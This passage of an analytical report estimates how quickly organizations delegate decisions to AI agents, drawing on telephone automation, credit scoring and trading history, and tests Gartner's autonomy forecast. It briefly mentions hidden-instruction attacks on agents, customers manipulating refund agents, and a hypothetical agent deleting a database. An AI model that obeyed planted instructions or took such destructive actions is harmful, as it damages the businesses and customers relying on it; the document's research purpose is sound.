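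Even for coding agents, the default is only part of the explanation, because many people changed their settings before the vendor changed the default. By June 2026, two months before that change, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to avoid some of its questions. Anthropic says almost everyone at the company was using auto mode before it became the default for customers.

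The August change will be hard to evaluate because Anthropic stopped charging most customers for the automatic checker at the same time, so any increase in the use of auto mode may be partly due to the lower price. A vendor can also run tests of a new default that few customers could afford. For example, Anthropic commissioned 720 attempts to trick its agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none succeeded in auto mode.

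How fast people adopt a system can depend as much on their circumstances as on the product. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that the move from ChatGPT to OpenAI's agent Codex in the first half of 2026 was smallest among individual users, larger among organizations and largest among OpenAI's own staff. The staff have no usage limits and readily share advice on using Codex, so price and know-how could account for much of the difference.

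Handovers also seem to happen faster when fewer people have to agree. One cabinet committee approved the Australian scheme, and one company could change a default for everyone who had never chosen a setting. By contrast, each bank had to decide separately whether to use scores, and each trading firm had to decide whether to automate. This explanation fits the fastest and some of the slowest handovers, but it was drawn up after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on another case.

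### The missing failures

The seven cases are a biased sample, because people mostly remember automated systems that lasted. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed banks about small-business scoring after half of the adopters had started using it in a single year. Nobody would have surveyed banks about software that five of them had tried and abandoned.

Suppose organizations begin 20 handovers. Ten last, eight end quietly within two years, and two end in scandal. A historian who finds only the ten that lasted and one of the scandals would conclude that organizations reverse 9% of handovers, when the true figure is 50%.

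The seven cases contain traces of such failures, including the AI tools that some security teams built and later scrapped. The survey of large banks recorded when current users had started, so a bank that had tried scoring and dropped it would probably have counted as never having adopted it.

The bias also affects the measured speeds. Researchers and vendors tend to start measuring once growth is conspicuous, which is usually when it is fastest. Large public failures also get more attention than quiet ones, few of which would lead to a Royal Commission. The one reversal among these seven cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often organizations take decisions back from automated systems.

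### Six decades to automate the telephone exchange

The American telephone network is a useful outside check because it had several advantages that should have made automation fast. Operators originally connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dallas followed in 1921 and New York in 1922, according to AT&T's *100 years ago*. The company converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

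In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied the reasons for the delay and reported that 32% of the telephones in AT&T's Bell System had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Time's *Business* gives an earlier figure of 1,496,000 automatic telephones out of 12,720,000 in 1925, or about 12%.

If these are all year-end figures, the odds rose by a factor of 11 in 15 years, from 0.133 to 1.5. That gives a 10-to-90 time of 27 years, between the two-year figures for energy and agricultural futures. The pace slowed, with a 10-to-90 time of 17 years based on the late 1920s and 38 years based on the 1930s, when the Depression had halted most planning of new conversions.

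The automatic telephone switch is a useful comparison because it completed each connection without anyone's approval. The comparison is inexact, since connecting a call takes less judgement than approving a loan, and callers took over part of the operator's work when they began to dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the early delay occurred because so much else depended on the operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped confused callers and handled emergencies. Dial service required new telephones, directories, wiring and sometimes buildings. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters beside the numbers on the dial. The company also had to teach the public to use the dial.

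A simplified version of their model shows why automating only one part might not save money. Suppose an activity such as billing costs 85 cents per unit of service when billing and switching are both manual. Automating the switching saves 10 cents, but the mismatch between automated switching and manual billing adds 15, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating billing too saves another 10 cents and removes the mismatch, so the cost falls to 65 cents. But the company must then buy new equipment for both activities, which may be worthwhile only in a large market.

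Market size also explains most of the later delay. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and exceeds a billion with 45,000 subscribers. Manual service became very expensive in big cities but remained manageable in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the rest. More than 40% of Americans lived in rural areas at the time.

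AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which could have made it complacent, but regulators set its prices partly according to its investment, so buying equipment could help it justify higher rates. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Both had state-run services and different regulations, so American regulation is unlikely to explain AT&T's slow pace. The comparison is weaker evidence about competition, because the British and Australian services did not operate in competitive markets either. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation by dividing customers among smaller networks, but they have no comparable competitive network with which to test this.

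The telephone case counts against the explanations that handovers go faster when errors are easy to correct and when they are noticed quickly. Wrong connections met both conditions, yet the handover took almost 60 years. Workload fits the case much better, since AT&T feared that continued growth would soon require it to employ most of the young women in American cities.

The AT&T case also shows that handovers aren't always fast when few people have to agree. AT&T had one corporate parent and its own equipment factory, although its regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. Central control helps most when the change requires little new equipment and few other changes. Anthropic could change a setting in software that its customers already had, while AT&T had to rebuild exchanges. Security teams are more like AT&T than like programmers in this respect, because a playbook has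 to work with many other tools and can break when one of them changes.

Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because it was puzzlingly slow to automate, so it is not a typical case either. Because dial service lasted, the case also cannot show how often organizations abandon automation.

### The patterns that remain

Usually, far more organizations use an automated system than let it make decisions. Among the large banks in the 1998 survey, 63% scored small-business loans, but only 26% used the score to approve or reject them automatically. The gap was proportionally wider among community banks, and wider still among security teams using AI.

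The exceptions are systems that would be almost useless if a person had to approve each action. An autopilot that needed approval for every movement of the controls would be more work than flying by hand, and a high-frequency trading program cannot wait for a person. A score or a security alert is useful as advice, so an organization can adopt it and choose later whether to let it decide. Robodebt is an exception for a different reason. The department could have used its new software to prepare cases for officers, but it had promised savings that depended on leaving the officers out.

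After a failure, organizations and regulators usually keep the automation and add limits. Stock exchanges introduced trading pauses after the flash crash, and the FAA asked for more training in manual flying. The Australian department also tried repairs first, and gave up averaging only when it faced defeat in court. Limits can contain the errors of a system that is usually right, but limiting the number or size of the debts would not have shown that people owed them. Commercial projects can also end without a scandal, as the scrapped security tools did.

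People have mostly kept the decisions that set limits for the machine, such as a fund manager's price limit, and the cases where the software's output is uncertain or a mistake would be expensive for the software's owner. Telephone operators likewise kept handling long-distance, information and emergency calls. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators, but the estimated fall in smaller cities was about 36%. (The paper's figure is "nearly 50%", which apparently treats a change of 0.44 in the logarithm as a percentage.) The operators who remained were older on average, which suggests that the remaining work needed more experience.

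Automatic landing reverses this division of labour, because pilots land by hand in clear weather and let the machine land in thick fog. The experiment at the American car lender also found that people did worst on the risky and complex loans that lenders most often reserve for them. So the decisions people keep are not always the ones they make better than a machine.

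## What the record implies for forecasts of AI agents' autonomy

Most forecasts about AI agents start with what the agents can do and how quickly they are improving. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with a group of similar past cases (the reference class), looks at how they turned out, and adjusts for stated differences. Suppose a bank plans to install new lending software in nine months, but ten similar projects elsewhere took between 14 and 30 months, with a median of 20. The forecaster starts at 20 months and goes lower only for a reason that someone can check, such as the bank having installed the same product at a subsidiary.

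Forecasting from similar past cases corrects for the common mistake of planning only for foreseeable steps and leaving out unforeseen delays. But the forecast depends on which cases count as similar, and much of the disagreement about how quickly organizations will hand decisions to AI agents is about that choice.

### Choosing the comparison

Suppose agents now make 1% of some kind of decision, and their share grows toward a ceiling of 100% at one of the speeds calculated for earlier handovers.

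| Reference class | 10-to-90 time | Agents' share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users writing standing rules | 2.1 years | Over 99% |
| Large US banks adopting credit scores | 4.3 years | 63% |
| Automated trading of metals futures | 15 years | 4% |
| US community banks adopting credit scores | 19 years | 3% |
| Dial telephones in the Bell System | 27 years | 2% |
| Automated trading of interest-rate futures | 43 years | 2% |

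The top row extends the pace of a short period in 2026 over five years, so it shouldn't be taken literally. It also counts programmers who have written a rule, and the two bank rows count banks that use a score, so none of the three measures a share of decisions. A forecast about that share should start with the 10-to-90 times of 15 to 43 years for the futures markets and the telephone exchanges, where the machine acted without approval.

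Those speeds may be too slow for the early years of a handover, because the futures data begin after the firms most eager to automate had done so. TABB Group's forecast of hedge funds' use of algorithms in 2012, for example, implied a 10-to-90 time of 3.4 years. AT&T also had to rebuild its exchanges, while a company that already runs an agent can give it more freedom by changing a setting. Both points are reasons to shorten the estimate, but neither is enough to work out by how much.

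### How many organizations let agents act

A forecast also needs a starting figure for the share of businesses that already let AI act alone. Official statistics measure this share poorly, though they give a good idea of how many businesses use AI at all. In the United States, between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

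*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because larger firms use AI more. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help with work that people still do.

If the other 34% let AI do some tasks by itself, about 6% of all firms do so. Weighted by employees, the figure is 11% if the same proportion holds in larger firms. These figures are only a rough guide to delegation, because an AI system can complete a task and still wait for someone to approve the result, and some firms may describe a system that answers routine emails automatically as help for their staff. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, so some employees may be delegating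 decisions without their employer's knowledge.

AI use is growing, but a change in the Census Bureau's survey makes it easy to overstate how fast. The Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Reported use rose from around 9% in mid-2025 under the old question to 18% under the new one. Those figures would imply a 10-to-90 time of less than three years, but some or all of the increase comes from the new wording.

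Under the new question, use reached just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a working paper by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Growth from 18% to 21% in about five months implies that use would take roughly ten years to rise from 10% to 90%. An error of one percentage point in the starting figure could shorten that estimate to 7 years or lengthen it to 15.

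The same working paper compared businesses' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, which was close to the actual share. Businesses can now predict their own adoption fairly well, at least six months ahead.

These figures cover AI of every kind, and they don't show whether a person approves what it does. In the surveys of security teams, which did cover approval, between 5% and 14% of respondents let AI act by itself. Those teams have unusual technical skill and reasons for caution, so they may not be representative of other departments.

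### Testing a forecast of 15%

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Unlike most forecasts about agents, this one concerns a share of decisions. Testing the forecast against a logistic curve requires a guess at the true share in 2024, because such a curve cannot start at zero.

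| Assumed share in 2024 | Implied 10-to-90 time | Implied share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 years | 4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 years | 1% |

The first row is generous to Gartner, because a starting share that rounds to 0% is below 0.5%, and the lower the starting share, the harder the forecast is to meet.

All three speeds are within the range for adoption. They are similar to those of large banks and mortgage lenders, which took four or five years on the same measure to start using their systems. But they are at least twice as fast as the shift in any of the futures markets, which provide the best data on decisions. For the forecast to be right, organizations would have to hand over decisions across all kinds of work about as fast as banks bought software for a single kind of loan.

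Organizations that use agents would also have to delegate a large share of their decisions. If employers with 32% of workers used agents in 2028, and decisions were spread evenly across workers, those employers would have to delegate 47% of their day-to-day decisions to reach 15% overall. If employers with 60% of workers used agents, they would still have to delegate 25%.

Gartner forecast in 2017 that adoption of security automation would reach 15% by 2020, but a year before the deadline it was still far short of that. One miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, but this forecast was only about whether organizations would adopt automation, not how many decisions they would hand over to it.

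The announcement does not define "decision", so nobody could tell in 2028 whether the new forecast had come true. For example, if 100 people in an office each make 50 decisions a day, and the office adds an agent that decides 1,000 times a day whether to reorder stock, the agent makes 17% of the office's decisions, even though the staff still decide everything they decided before.

A checkable forecast of AI agents' autonomy would list the kinds of decision that people made in 2024, such as approving an invoice or scheduling a repair, and count only those. It would count a decision as autonomous if nobody approved it before it took effect. It would also have to specify how to count cases where an agent replaces older software. If an agent replaces a credit score that already decided loan applications automatically, agents' share of decisions rises even though no person has handed anything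 over. To check the forecast, researchers would need logs from a random sample of employers, including those that use no agents.

Gartner's other forecasts are easier to check, but they measure how many applications or governments have agents, not how much those agents decide. In June 2025 Gartner expected 33% of business applications to include agentic AI by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) expected 40% to have agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The definitions may differ, but in both cases an accounting program with an agent counts even if no user has turned it on. In March 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments would deploy agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. A government that automated decisions on one minor permit would count as much as one that automated its whole welfare system.

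Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. This is compatible with the 15% forecast, since the surviving projects could be much larger. But a cancelled project can return decisions to people, so the surviving projects would have to grow faster to compensate.

### The case for slow delegation

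*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for slow change. They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest economic effects to take decades, even if the technology keeps improving quickly. Their argument is about AI's effects in general, so each premise needs a separate check to see whether it holds for handing decisions to AI.

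They begin with safety. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

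This is good evidence that organizations are slow to use new methods where mistakes are serious. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because a simple method can act without approval as easily as a complex one. Australia's automated debt system, for example, did little more than divide a yearly income by 26.

The next premise is that organizations change slowly. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners rearranged buildings and jobs around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In *AI Deployment and Productivity*, Nomura and Tatsumi (2026) also conclude that a key bottleneck is firms' ability to build AI into their operations. Tatsumi works for Accenture, which sells services to help firms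 do this.

The telephone exchanges and the security playbooks that broke whenever another tool changed both fit this premise well. But the premise mainly explains why organizations start slowly. A retailer may need two years to connect an agent to its payment records, and could then remove the approval step in a day.

The third premise is a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models released over 24 months. They found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency, which they calculate by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed.

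Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of refund request and get 90% of all attempts right. One succeeds nine times out of ten on every kind, so its consistency is 0.64. The other always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, so its consistency is 1. A company can send the tenth kind to an employee and let the second agent decide the rest, but it doesn't know which of the first agent's decisions to check.

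Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a database the rest of the time would still score highly. Their results predate the models released since February 2026, which may have narrowed the gap. The distinction between accuracy and consistency still matters when choosing which decisions to delegate.

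Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of advanced AI, partly because badly controlled systems would make too many mistakes to be profitable. But they do not expect people to approve every action. They think a system that required this would either have its actions approved without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. An agent working under those controls acts without prior approval, so its decisions count as delegated. In the future they describe, people could therefore stay in control while delegating a very high share of decisions.

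*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later post in their newsletter, defends the claim about speed. It argues that "deployment is not diffusion", because a product can reach millions of people who hardly use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower "thinking" models, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. That rise would imply a 10-to-90 time of about 45 years, though a one-point change could easily be due to chance.

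They repeated the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which lists the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change would limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would. They now emphasise that institutions need reform, so they do not treat every delay as a benefit.

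*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that full automation is only one direction AI could take, and that developers could design more systems to work with people. If they did, the share of some decisions delegated to agents might level off well below 100%, even if agents could make all of them. The paper proposes this direction but doesn't predict what developers will do.

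### The case for fast delegation

The first argument for expecting agents to gain autonomy quickly is that a vendor can deliver an agent to every customer at once, and can change its default setting just as quickly, as Microsoft and Anthropic have done. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. "Slightly" seems about right for a company that has yet to connect an agent to its records, but too weak where the product is already in use and only a permission has to change.

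A general agent can also attempt new tasks from written instructions, so a company may not have to start again for each one. By contrast, banks needed a new scorecard for small businesses even after decades of scoring consumers, and security engineers wrote a playbook for each kind of alert. A company using an agent still has to find out whether it does each new task well. An agent's good record on invoices is little evidence that it will handle complaints well, and much of what employees know about handling complaints may not be written down.

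Competition is another reason to expect organizations to hand over decisions quickly. If one retailer answers refund requests in seconds, its rivals may have to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to cut corners on safety have been extremely common, with examples from steamboats to meatpacking, but they think regulation can end such races by making companies pay for the harm they cause. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence after taking more risks. But wrongly refused refunds can be harder to notice than a car crash, because customers may never learn that they were entitled to the money.

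The remaining premise is that agents are improving quickly. The strongest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

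Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. From this, they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. Simpler extrapolations give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The forecast is serious, but its sudden change shows how sensitive it is to a single new estimate.

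Even if a forecast of AI agents' capabilities is right, predicting how many decisions organizations will delegate to them requires a separate forecast about permission. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents can handle nearly all office work by 2028, and a 20% chance that, if they can, a typical employer will let them make most of its decisions by then. The chance of both is 10%. A forecaster could double the first number without learning anything about the second.

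Forecasts of AI's capabilities and of agents' autonomy can even diverge. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make highly capable AI systems safe, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If more people shared their view of AI's capabilities, some employers might give agents less freedom.

The forecasts are not fully independent either. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, or do work that nobody can check in a reasonable time. They could also help companies with the slow work of connecting systems and rewriting procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework held unless there was a discontinuity of that kind, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

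### A forecast for small refunds

A forecast for one well-defined decision is easier to make and check than a forecast for all work. One such decision is whether to refund a customer who asks for $50 or less. A forecast could estimate the share of these requests delegated to AI agents, out of all those made in a year to American companies with at least 250 employees, except the types that fixed rules already settled automatically in 2026. A request counts as delegated if an AI agent pays or refuses it and no employee approves that decision first.

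Small refunds are good candidates to delegate to an AI agent because checking them costs a lot compared with the refund itself. If an employee's review costs $4 and the average refund is $25, letting the agent decide saves money as long as it wrongly pays fewer than 16 of every 100 requests. For refunds averaging $500, it would have to wrongly pay fewer than one in 100. These thresholds leave out the cost of losing customers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

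No survey reports what share of small refunds AI agents settle, so the forecast has to assume a starting value. About 11% of American workers may be at firms where AI does some tasks by itself. If a third of those firms let an agent settle refunds, and those agents settle half of the small ones, the share is just under 2%. The forecast starts at 2% at the end of 2026, though anything from 1% to 5% would be defensible.

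The ceiling is 80%, because companies will probably keep a person for suspected fraud, legal threats and customers who refuse to deal with a machine. The precedents of futures and telephones suggest a transition of 15 to 43 years. A shorter time is justified here because each mistake is small, requests are numerous, and one vendor can supply many companies. The slow path therefore assumes 20 years and the middle path 8, which is a matter of judgement. The fast path assumes 4 years, about as long as large banks took to adopt credit scores.

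| 10-to-90 time | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 8 years | 2% | 6% | 23% | 69% |
| 4 years | 2% | 15% | 69% | 80% |

The delegated share of small refunds would reach 15% by the end of 2028 only on the fast path. Small refunds should be easier to delegate than most decisions, so Gartner's forecast of 15% for all day-to-day work decisions looks too high, unless it includes very minor decisions or the starting share is well above 2%.

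The forecast depends heavily on the starting share. On the middle path, the figure for 2031 would be 13% with a start of 1% and 41% with a start of 5%. The ceiling has little effect at first but more later. Lowering it to 60% would reduce the middle figure from 23% to 21% for 2031 and from 69% to 54% for 2036. A careful survey of how companies handle refunds today would therefore improve the forecast more than further debate about the ceiling.

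A first measurement at the end of 2027 would do little to show which path adoption is following, because the slow and middle paths would differ by only about one percentage point. By the end of 2028, the three paths would be far enough apart for a good survey to distinguish them, if it used the same denominator.

Some events should change the forecast sooner. If a major supplier of customer-service software made automatic refunds the default, the share could jump within weeks. Forecasters should then restart from the new level, without assuming that similar jumps will follow every year. If customers learned which stories persuade an agent to pay, companies might bring back approval and the share would fall, which none of the three paths allows for. Rabanser and colleagues did not test agents against deliberate attacks of this kind, so their reliability scores would give little warning.

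If a law required a person to confirm every refusal, the ceiling would fall to the share of requests that agents approve. Freddie Mac's mortgage software divides work in a similar way. Evidence that agents had become more consistent at handling refunds would be a much stronger reason to move from the middle path towards the fast one than a higher score on a general test of ability.
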